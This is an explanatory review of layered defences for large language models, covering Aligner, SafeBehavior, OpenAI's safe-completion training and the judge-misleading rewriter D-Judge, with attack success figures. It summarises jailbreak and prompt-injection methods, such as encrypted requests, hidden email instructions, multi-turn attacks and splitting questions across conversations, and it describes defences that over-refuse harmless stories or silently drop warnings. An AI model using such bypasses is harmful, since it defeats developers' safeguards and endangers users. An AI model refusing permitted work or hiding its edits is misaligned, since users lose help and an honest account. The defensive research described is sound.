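# Rewriting answers, ranking permissions and requiring agreement between models: layered defences for large language models

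## What layered defences protect against, and how they are measured

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt. Companies deploy these models as chat assistants and as agents, which are programs that let the model use tools to do things like search a mailbox, run code or make a payment. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Many also add safeguards around the trained model, and a layered defence combines several of these. Response rewriting changes the model's finished answer before the user receives it. Permission control sets rules for what effects each instruction, user or tool call may have. Consensus filtering releases an answer only if several models agree on it.

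### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a school has a homework helper trained to give hints but not final answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 4 and gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a maths teacher reads the solution aloud, and the helper writes the play with the solution in it.

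Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *SoK*. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, and appears in the titles of several papers below.) The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P_harm that the model would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends the resulting jailbreak prompt P_j = T(P_harm). The attack succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the response fulfils the intent of P_harm. The judge never sees P_j, because the transformation may have made the original request unrecognisable. In the homework helper example, the attack succeeds if the play contains the solution.

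In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to try to redirect it. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to tell every contact that Saturday's picnic has moved to Sunday. If the assistant sends those emails, the injection has worked, even though developers don't train models to refuse such requests.

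The two categories overlap. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish them by separating an attack's route (the user's prompt, a retrieved page, stored memory, a tool's output) from its goal (bypassing a safety policy, stealing data, triggering an unauthorised action). They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy. Hidden text that got a model to give weapon instructions would therefore count as a jailbreak, unlike the picnic message.

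Training protects fairly well against plain requests. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put 100 harmful requests to eleven models, first unaltered and then using up to twenty attack methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but it gave harmful answers in 41.8 percent of cases under GPTFUZZER, a program that mutates jailbreak templates. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1 percent to 68 percent under CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a code-completion exercise. These are each model's worst results. GPT-5.2's average over sixteen attacks was only 4.7 percent, but an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

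According to Wei and colleagues, cited in *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), safety training can fail to carry over because an input is unlike anything in that training or because the safety objective conflicts with the model's other abilities. The school play exploits this conflict, since the helper is good at writing plays on request. An older survey, *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), lists disguises that move a request into areas where the model is competent but poorly protected, including Morse code, languages with little safety data, role-play and table filling. Developers can train against the disguises they know about, but nobody has a complete list.

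Prompt injection also occurs because models lack a mechanism for separating trusted commands from untrusted ones, which Hong and colleagues describe as overreliance on instructions. The user's request and the email both reach the model as text.

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls jailbreaks inevitable, because training data are always incomplete and generation is uncertain. That is an argument about hallucination, meaning false output that no one intended, which the survey elsewhere distinguishes from jailbreaks. Measured results are a better reason to want defences outside the model.

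### One request, and where each defence acts

In the email example, the user types a prompt, and the developer's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The model processes both and makes a tool call to fetch the unread mail. The software runs the call and returns the messages, which is when the hidden picnic instruction enters. The model then either writes its summary or makes another tool call, perhaps to send mail. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

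Many systems place a guard model somewhere along this path. This separate model classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. Chen and colleagues give Llama Guard, used on outputs, as an example. When the guard blocks, the system typically returns a stock refusal instead of the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker then needs a single prompt that both draws the harmful answer out of the main model and gets the guard to return "allow".

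Response rewriting changes the finished answer before it reaches the user. The user still gets the play, but with a hint in place of the teacher's line.

Permission control can rank the system prompt above the user's instructions, and the user's instructions above anything in an email. It can also sit between the model and the mail program and block messages to any address the user did not name. The strict version follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs, so a model summarising mail would have no permission to send it.

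Consensus filtering, the last layer, releases an answer only if a set number of models accept it or could have produced it. Otherwise the system abstains, returning no answer. Unlike rewriting, consensus filtering does not edit the answer. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes AutoDefense, in which several model agents examine an answer and the user then gets either a refusal or the original text.

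The position of a defence matters a great deal for agents. Hong and colleagues note that output checks cannot undo tool actions that have already run. Once the picnic emails have gone out, for example, correcting the summary does not recall them. Mia and colleagues found in their experiments that the final response could be filtered and harmless even when the planning, memory or tool steps behind it were unsafe. Preventing harmful actions therefore requires a check before the tool runs, because a defence that inspects only the final message can stop only harmful text.

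Rewriting the answer is also different from rewriting the prompt, though papers use similar words for both. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) rewrites the user's prompt p into p′ = T(p), and the model then produces the response r = M(p′). A response rewriter leaves p alone and changes r. The prompt rewriter has only the wording of the request to work from, and if it misjudges a harmless question, the user may get a good answer to something she did not ask. A response rewriter can work from the actual answer, but it must wait for the model to finish.

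All of these defences can be fixed or dynamic. A fixed defence applies the same block list to everyone. Hong and colleagues tested one such input filter, which strikes out words such as "bomb" and "kill". It would also remove "kill" from a programmer's harmless question about how to kill a frozen process. A dynamic defence responds to the particular request or conversation. It may allow a tool call for one task and refuse it for another, or alter a single sentence in an answer. Wang and colleagues use "dynamic" more narrowly, for guardrails that modify the input instead of only analysing it.

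### What the numbers mean

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer or action. A false refusal occurs when the defended system refuses or blocks a harmless request. Utility is how well the defended system still does its ordinary tasks, and researchers choose a measure that suits the task, such as correct answers on a quiz, instructions followed or errands completed. Delay is the average response time with the defence minus the average time without it. Mia and colleagues observe that in an agent this delay may recur at every planning step and tool call.

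Papers often lead with the attack success rate, which is of little use on its own for judging a defence. The invented counts below illustrate this. Each system faces the same 100 attacks and the same 1,000 harmless requests.

| System | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 5 | 900 |
| Defence A | 2 | 300 | 630 |
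| Defence B | 8 | 15 | 885 |
| Defence C | 2 | 5 | 450 |

A and C both have an attack success rate of 2 percent, compared with 8 percent for B. But A refuses nearly a third of its honest users. C refuses almost none of them but spoils half the answers, perhaps by rewriting everything into vague advice, and its false-refusal rate doesn't reflect this loss of utility. Attack success rate is not enough to rank defences, since a program that refused every request would score zero.

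A compares even less favourably with B when attacks make up a realistic share of requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 requests A stops six more attacks than B but refuses about 28,500 more harmless requests, or roughly 4,700 for each extra attack stopped. That trade would be absurd if the attacks sought a recipe, but a developer might accept it if they sought help with a pathogen.

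In tests by Hong and colleagues, a fixed phrase filter on outputs cut the average attack success rate from 26.5 to 2.7 percent, but also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points.

The undefended row is needed to judge how much a defence contributes. B removed four-fifths of the successful attacks, but if the bare model had let through only nine, the same final figure of eight would mean that B did almost nothing. Mia and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the gain over the model's own training. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. Ministral-8B, a small model, answered 55.2 percent of the plain harmful requests put to it by Hong and colleagues, but only 24.8 percent on average once attacks had disguised them. In some cases, small models could not decode the disguise.

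Measured attack success also depends on the judge used to decide whether an attack worked. Early work often counted an attack as successful if the response lacked phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses refusals worded differently. Later judges are mostly models, and their results can depend on the input they are given. Hong and colleagues ran the same saved outputs twice through HarmBench, a classifier that reads each response together with a description of the behaviour sought. It marked 83 to 94 percent of the outputs as harmful when the description was the disguised prompt, but only 3 to 18 percent when it was the original plain request, as the definition by Xu and colleagues requires. For their main results, Hong and colleagues used a judge that reads only the output. On this evidence, attack success rates from two different papers are barely comparable unless the judges match.

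An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed when repeated, because models usually sample their answers with some randomness. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, 35 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

### Attackers who adapt

Patient attackers also learn from failed attempts. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, whereas a fixed or static test replays attacks written earlier. Many evaluations use fixed tests. *AlcaTRAz*, for example, distinguishes attackers who know that a defence is present from those who do not, but its experiments use fixed attacks and so measure the defence only against unaware attackers.

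Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight published injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50 percent. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the success rate of the best attack on each defence, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones on the small model Qwen3-4B. The selection of cases may account for part of that gap, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from a subset of 40 described as vulnerable.

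Studies differ in how much the attacker knows. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and refines it separately against each defence, using feedback that can include the defence's explanations. The attacker cannot change the user's task, the agent or the defence. If the defence raises alarms, the attack counts as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.

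*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check in ordinary application code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result is impressive, but the case is favourable because the defender knows the secret in advance and can write code to look for it. A harmful explanation is harder to detect this way because it can be worded in any number of ways.

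### Why developers stack defences

A stack applies several defences to the same request in a fixed order, such as a guard model on the prompt, then permission rules on tool calls, then a rewriter on the answer. The usual reason for stacking defences is that one layer catches what another misses. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) likewise describes joint defences as a way to make up for the limits of any single strategy.

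*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that making one detector 10 percent better on a fixed benchmark typically does little against an adaptive attacker, who still faces the same kind of obstacle. Adding a check that works by a different mechanism forces the attacker to defeat both with the same input. The paper suggests building such checks on things an attacker cannot easily manipulate, such as where a piece of text came from and whether different models disagree about it. Permission control can use the text's origin, and consensus filtering uses disagreement between models. The argument assumes that the layers miss different attacks. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same ones.

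## Correcting a harmful answer: Aligner and SafeBehavior

Response rewriting can remove the harmful part of an answer and keep the rest. Some developers use a separate model to correct the main model's answers, while others prompt the main model to check and revise its own draft.

### Aligner: a small model that edits a larger one

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate corrector. They collected 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving unchanged any that already met the standard. This produced about 50,000 triples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c.

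The corrector, written μ, learns to produce y_c when given x and y_o. If φ stands for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the objective is:

minimise over φ: −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

E is the average over the triples, so the loss is low when the corrector assigns high probability to the corrections in the data. This is ordinary supervised training, except that the input contains a draft answer as well as the question.

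Training the corrector on this objective also lowers an upper bound on the loss of the two models together. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the main model drafts answer y. The pair can reach y_c from any draft, so the total probability of y_c is the sum of μ(y_c | y, x) · π(y | x) over all drafts y. That sum is at least as large as its term for y_o, so the pair's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the sum, is at most −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x). The second term does not depend on the corrector, so training the corrector lowers the bound without access to the main model's parameters. But the bound is close to the true loss only if the main model might plausibly have written y_o. GPT-4 would rarely write what Alpaca wrote, so the derivation gives little assurance that the corrector will work on GPT-4, and this had to be tested.

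Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. This warm-up improved the final results. It also taught the corrector to fall back on copying, which they credit for Aligner working well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

The researchers then used Aligner to correct answers from eleven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 chat models, without retraining it for any of them. GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared each corrected answer with the original. The score is the percentage of comparisons the correction won minus the percentage it lost, so 50 wins, 25 losses and 25 ties would give 25 percent. On two sets of harmful questions, Aligner-7B (seven billion parameters) averaged 23.8 percent for harmlessness and 21.9 percent for helpfulness. The abstract gives 68.9 percent for helpfulness, but that figure matches the average of two other tests,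 on emotional conversations and dialogue summaries, which have little to do with safety.

Models with little safety training gained most. On one of the harmful sets, the harmlessness score was 70.7 percent for Alpaca-7B and 4.1 percent for Llama2-70B-Chat. GPT-4 averaged 26.9 percent over both sets, which is surprisingly high for a model that already refused many such requests. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to avoid ties wherever possible. In one printed example, GPT-4 declines in a single line to recommend brothels in Tokyo, and Aligner replaces this with a paragraph of refusal. A judge discouraged from calling two refusals equal will often pick one, and a politer refusal is then scored as a less harmful answer.

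Aligner's main attraction is that a developer trains it once and can attach it to any model, including one available only through a company's interface. For a main model with 70 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's ratings, takes 22.5 times the training resources of Aligner-7B. However, Aligner adds a delay to every request, because the corrector writes the whole answer out again after the main model has finished. *Aligner* doesn't give this delay in seconds, but reports that the corrector runs at about the speed of a chat model of its own size. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a successor that corrects one sentence at a time, copying satisfactory sentences and rewriting the others.

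### Broken formats

An outside test found a much larger loss of quality. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Aligner with its own rewriter, which rewords answers to mislead automated attackers. The comparison used GPT-4 as the base model and IFEval, a test built from instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of bullet points. When Aligner rewrote the answers, the share that obeyed every instruction in the prompt (strict prompt-level accuracy) fell from 0.77 to 0.39, so Aligner spoiled about half of the answers that had been right.

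Suppose a user asks for a picnic invitation in exactly three lines, without capital letters, and the main model gets it right. A corrector trained to be kind and careful then adds a fourth line about sun cream. The new line is harmless and may be helpful, but it breaks the three-line limit. Aligner receives the question as well as the draft, so it has access to the format requirement. However, its standing instruction is to make the answer more helpful and harmless, and the principles behind its training corrections concern helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It is trained to keep a format only where the human or model that wrote a correction happened to preserve one. Even an answer that needs no correction passes through a small model, which must reproduce it exactly.

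Gong and colleagues do not explain the loss, so this account is an inference, but IFEval's loose score supports it. That score does not penalise superficial additions, such as an extra opening or closing line, yet it fell just as far, from 0.80 to 0.41. Such additions alone therefore cannot explain the damage.

On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to 80 varied questions out of ten, the average dropped from 8.99 to 8.21. Extraction, which involves pulling specified information out of a text, fell most, from 9.38 to 7.40. Ji and colleagues had reported a 5 percent gain on the same benchmark for GPT-4 with Aligner-7B. If they scored it like their other comparisons, that is four more wins than losses in 80 questions, which is weak evidence against a fall of this size. Gong and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and grading by a model leaves some room for bias. IFEval leaves very little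 because a program checks the answers.

The same paper tested Aligner against five multi-turn jailbreaks, using GPT-4o as the main model. Average attack success fell only from 58.3 to 47.3 percent. This result may understate Aligner's effect, because Gong and colleagues describe judging success on the main model's answer before any rewriting. If they did so here too, a harmful draft that Aligner corrected would still count as a successful attack.

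### SafeBehavior: revising only the doubtful answers

Aligner passes every answer through the corrector. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites only answers that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. It gives the main model a series of prompts in three stages instead of training a corrector.

In the first stage, the model summarises the user's request, which is meant to strip away disguises such as code words or irrelevant background. If the intent is clearly harmful, the system refuses without drafting an answer. Otherwise the model labels the request "safe" or "borderline" and records its apparent purpose and any risky elements.

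In the second stage, the model drafts an answer and then examines it, listing harmful content, possible effects and evidence. It ends with a score S between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be harmful. A threshold τ, set to 0.3, determines what happens next:

| Score | With τ = 0.3 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S < τ | below 0.3 | Release the answer unchanged |
| τ ≤ S ≤ 1 − τ | 0.3 to 0.7 | Revise the answer |
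| S > 1 − τ | above 0.7 | Refuse |

In the third stage, the model rewrites a doubtful answer using the safety policy, the user's question and the list of risks. The prompt ranks safety above both the original answer and the user's intent, and allows the model to skip or simplify anything it is unsure about. The system then returns the revised answer without checking it again.

The scoring prompt allows only five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so at τ = 0.3 the system revises an answer only when S is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that attack success hardly changes with τ and interpret this as robustness. Some of that stability comes from the five-value scale, because every τ above 0.25 and up to 0.5 sorts the scores the same way.

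One example in the paper goes through all three stages. The user supplies a template for a dystopian story set in 2145, in which a software developer called Marcus releases "Locatify", an app that hides in every device and tracks people's locations. The first stage labels the request borderline, with a confidence of 0.74, because it is fiction but could drift into working instructions for covert surveillance. The model therefore drafts the story. The second stage identifies privacy invasion and monitoring without consent, recommends revision and gives S = 0.5. In the third stage, the model keeps Marcus and the dystopia but leaves the tracking abstract, and the characters now debate consent, data minimisation and independent audits. The revised story gives no instructions for stalking, though it is probably duller.

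In another example, the system is overcautious. The template is a story about a hacker, Kael, who is about to begin an operation against a totalitarian government. It still has a placeholder where an attacker would insert the harmful question, so the printed version contains no technical request. The second stage gave it the maximum score of 1.0 and refused, listing the story's premise as evidence.

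Zhao and colleagues tested SafeBehavior on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They built most of the attacks from 150 harmful scenarios. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | How it works | Qwen alone | Qwen with SafeBehavior | Mistral alone | Mistral with SafeBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Appends a string found by searching with the model's gradients | 44 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
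| Papillon | Mutates prompts automatically and keeps those that work | 34 | 5 | 24 | 8 |
| IFSJ | Adds sample exchanges and special formatting markers | 50 | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| DeepInception | Nests stories inside stories | 74 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| PPPI | Disguises the request as a policy file, with role-play | 84 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

The evaluation also included Siege, in which an attacking model refines its prompts over several turns. Siege succeeded in 14 percent of cases against SafeBehavior and 96 percent against Self-Examination, a simpler defence in which the model only checks whether its own output is harmful. This is the more informative result because Siege adapts to the defended system's responses, although it was not designed with knowledge of SafeBehavior.

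The rate of false refusals, which the paper calls false positives, was zero on both models. To test for them, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 write 150 borderline scenarios that comply with OpenAI's policy. Most of the seven rival defences also scored between 0 and 2 percent, so the test barely distinguishes between the defences. Like any count of refusals, it doesn't detect good answers that revision has made vague. Scores on a short multiple-choice knowledge test stayed level, but such questions would rarely reach the third stage.

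Zhao and colleagues also tested each stage separately. Revision alone gave the weakest protection, with an average attack success rate of 10 percent, compared with 6 percent for the intent check alone and 3 percent for the examination alone. The first two stages without revision let through 1 percent of Papillon attacks and none of the others, slightly better than the full system, presumably because this version refuses doubtful answers instead of revising them. The third stage is therefore worth including only if the revised answers are useful, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure.

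The SafeBehavior paper shows running times only in charts, without exact numbers. SafeBehavior was the fastest defence against GCG and DeepInception because the intent check stopped most of those prompts. Its speed was middling against Papillon, and it was slow on Qwen against IFSJ, whose long prompts often reached the later stages. The charts cover only attacks. An ordinary request can't exit early, so it needs at least three calls to the model (intent check, answer, examination), where an undefended system makes one. Most users would therefore wait longer than the charts suggest.

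### Teaching the main model to give the safe part

OpenAI produces the same kind of answer without a second model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 was trained to write the permissible part of an answer in the first place. This avoids an extra pass and the risk that an editor will break the format. However, only someone who can train the main model can use this method, whereas a customer can attach a corrector to a rented model.

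The motivation was a weakness in training that teaches a model when to refuse. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was phrased as a dry engineering problem but flatly refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to", although both versions asked for the same information. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 declined to provide the specifications, explained why, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

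Training has two steps. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a high-level answer to a request that policy restricts, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. It then practises with a reward equal to h × s. Here s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. An answer can earn h directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative. Some invented scores show the effect:

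| Answer to a borderline request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The reward is higher for a safe overview than for a bare refusal, as intended. But because the reward is the product of the two scores, extra helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation, as in the last row. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness under strict safety constraints, which this formula only approximates.

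Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the better-controlled experiment, two versions of a smaller model differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to low-severity failures. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal one point and a refusal with some safety education two.

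GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models also differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 percent.

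OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results do not measure the attack success rate under jailbreaks and cannot be compared with SafeBehavior's. Researchers also disagree about how far to move away from refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

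### How corrections fail

A corrector can remove only the harm it detects. Aligner tends to copy unfamiliar material, which preserves good answers but also harmful ones of a kind absent from its training data. A small corrector may also lack the knowledge needed to detect the danger in a passage written by a stronger model. In SafeBehavior, the same model writes, examines and revises the answer, so a gap in its knowledge affects all three stages. If it wrongly scores a harmful answer at 0.25, the user receives that answer unchanged.

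Revision can also change parts of an answer that were fine. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a parent has caught a daughter watching videos against the rules. Alpaca advises taking the tablet away, while Aligner's version advises against that and recommends an open conversation. The new advice may be better, but it reverses the original answer to a question that posed no danger. Revision can make answers less accurate too. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, Aligner-7B improved most models' results but lowered GPT-4's by 1.2 percent. The loss is small, but it fits the concern that a weaker model can do little to improve a stronger model's factual accuracy. SafeBehavior is allowed to simplify anything doubtful, so it could remove a necessary warning along with a dangerous instruction.

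A partial answer may still be useful to an attacker. The policy that Yuan and colleagues describe lets a model give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no operational detail. Someone can then ask about each item in the overview separately, perhaps in different conversations, so that each answer looks acceptable by itself. Partial answers are also more useful to an automated attacker than a stock refusal. Siege, for example, scores each reply for partial compliance and builds on the most promising ones. Neither SafeBehavior nor safe-completion training, as described, keeps track of what a user has learned in earlier conversations.

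Finally, the user may not know that the answer has been changed, because SafeBehavior's revision prompt forbids any explanation or commentary. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and the reviser drops the lower limit for patients with kidney disease, she has no reason to check the dose elsewhere, as she would after a refusal. GPT-5's reply to the firework question avoids this problem by stating which details it is withholding. Such a notice does show an attacker that the defence was triggered, but an ordinary refusal reveals just as much, so this is a poor reason for developers to leave the notice out.

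## Rewording answers to mislead an automated attacker: D-Judge

D-Judge, which Gong and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is designed to disrupt programs that attack over many turns and rely on another model to measure their progress. It is meant to change how an answer sounds without changing its content, whereas Aligner and SafeBehavior try to remove the harm from it.

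### How a judge steers an attack

Many multi-turn jailbreaks, like Siege, are programs that run without a person. A judge model scores how far each answer fulfils the harmful goal, for example from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (everything the attacker wanted). After a low score, the program tries another approach in its next message. After a higher one, it builds on what worked, and at the top score it usually stops and records a success.

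Suppose a pupil runs such a program against the homework helper to get the solution to question 4. The helper gives only a hint, which should score 2. If the hint sounds like a worked solution and the judge gives it a 5, the program stops and the pupil has only the hint. If the judge gives it a 4, the program continues with an approach that was not working.

This defence depends on judges reacting to wording. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model restyle 100 answers, and human annotators agreed that the restyling almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. When the answers read like stories, the share of harmful ones that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12 to 36 percent, while Llama Guard's results hardly changed. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that most of the eight safety judges they tested barely reacted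 to tone, and that a grading prompt focused on content cut one judge's errors about tenfold. How well D-Judge works therefore probably depends on which judge the attacker uses.

### Training the rewriter

Gong and colleagues built the rewriter from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. They took 17,988 answers from a public safety dataset, avoiding those that were clearly safe or already as unsafe as the scale allowed. For each answer, a model wrote five versions meant to sound more harmful and five meant to sound less so. Llama Guard then estimated the probability p that each version was unsafe. If r is the original answer and r̃ a rewrite, the change is:

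Δp = p(r̃) − p(r)

A rewrite counted as successful if Δp had the intended sign and the meaning stayed the same. The researchers checked the meaning with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. D-Judge requires the original and the rewrite to follow from each other. "The picnic is on Saturday" follows from "The picnic is at noon on Saturday", but the reverse isn't true because the shorter sentence doesn't give the time.

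One of the paper's examples concerns illegal downloads. The original answer mentions that some people use peer-to-peer technology or file-hosting sites and that the consequences can include fines and jail. The harsher version turns the same material into commands, which raises Llama Guard's probability from 0.47 to 0.9997 and a judge's score from 3 to 4 out of 5. The milder version adds words like "might" and "could", which lowers the probability to 0.20 and the score to 2.

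Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, as with Aligner, but the target is an answer that sounds worse. Gong and colleagues used 64,902 pairs, each with a milder and a harsher version of the same answer, to train the rewriter to produce the harsher version from the milder one.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, trains on comparisons. Each of 44,635 examples contains an original answer with its instruction (together x), a preferred rewrite y_w that Llama Guard rated more harmful, and a rejected rewrite y_l that it rated less harmful. With θ as the rewriter's parameters, the objective is:

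minimise over θ: −E[log σ(β · (log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))))]

Here π_θ is the probability that the rewriter produces a given text, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the comparison. The loss falls when the rewriter favours y_w over y_l more strongly than the frozen copy does. Comparing against the copy discourages the rewriter from drifting far from what it learned in the first stage. The method needs only Llama Guard's ranking of the two rewrites, so the exact probabilities Llama Guard assigns matter less.

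After the second stage, 58.4 percent of rewrites of test answers kept their meaning and flipped Llama Guard's verdict from safe to unsafe, up from 47.2 percent. The rewriter also worked on judges not used in its training. With GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, it raised the scores of 45 to 70 percent of answers, depending on the judge and the scoring scale. A StrongREJECT judge, which follows a stricter rubric, gave higher scores to 56.4 percent of rewritten answers, so strict grading alone may not protect an attacker from D-Judge.

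When D-Judge is running, every answer goes through the rewriter and then the two-way meaning check. If a rewrite fails the check, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

The entailment check is imperfect. Gong and colleagues asked people whether 100 rewrites gave the same amount of actionable information as the originals. The published percentages imply that people accepted 75 of them. The check accepted 60, of which people considered 54 faithful, so about one in ten of the rewrites it accepted changed the usable information. A simpler measure of text similarity did almost as well on this sample, accepting 60 rewrites, of which 53 were faithful.

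People were also asked only about actionable information, not about tone or certainty. In the download example, the original answer says that offences "could be committed", but the check passed the harsher version, which states that the conduct is an offence.

### Results against five attacks

The main experiment used 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, which includes both a set of test requests and a classifier. GPT-4o was the defended model. Qwen3Guard was the best of the three guard models tested. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

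| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8 | 54.7 | 12.0 |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5 | 54.1 | 6.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1 | 15.1 | 5.0 |
| X-Teaming | 73.0 | 58.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 40.4 | 8.6 |

Gong and colleagues judged each attack by GPT-4o's final answer, as it stood before D-Judge rewrote it. Scoring the rewritten answer would have been unreliable, since D-Judge is built to distort such scores. The drop to 8.6 percent therefore means that GPT-4o itself was producing fewer harmful answers by the time the attacks ended, because the attacking programs had either stopped too early or followed bad guidance.

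To standardise the five attacks, the researchers rebuilt them so that judge scores controlled their progress. This favoured D-Judge because it made every attack depend on the signal that D-Judge distorts.

Early stopping also accounts for part of the effect. When Gong and colleagues let X-Teaming, the hardest of the five attacks for D-Judge, continue after reaching the top score, D-Judge still cut its success from 73.0 percent to 30.8 percent, compared with 17.0 percent when X-Teaming stopped early. Even without early stopping, the attacking program has little basis for deciding which answers to build on if most score near the top.

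D-Judge's effect also depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. In a separate X-Teaming test on a four-point scale, D-Judge reduced attack success from 51.6 to 6.4 percent with GPT-4o as the judge, from 59.8 to 25.3 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 65.2 to 34.8 percent with GPT-5.4. In the worst case, with the newer GPT-5.4, the attacker kept about half of the original success rate. Warning the judge that answers might have been reworded made little difference, and success still fell from 72.2 to 17.0 percent. But a warning is a fairly weak adaptation, and a judge trained on D-Judge's rewrites would be a harder test.

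D-Judge also protected other models against X-Teaming. The attack's success rate fell from 88.6 to 20.1 percent on Llama-3.3-70B and from 11.0 to 2.6 percent on GPT-5.4. The success rates of two single-turn attacks that use scores to search for a working prompt also fell, PAIR's from 64.0 to 30.0 percent and TAP's from 80.2 to 36.0 percent.

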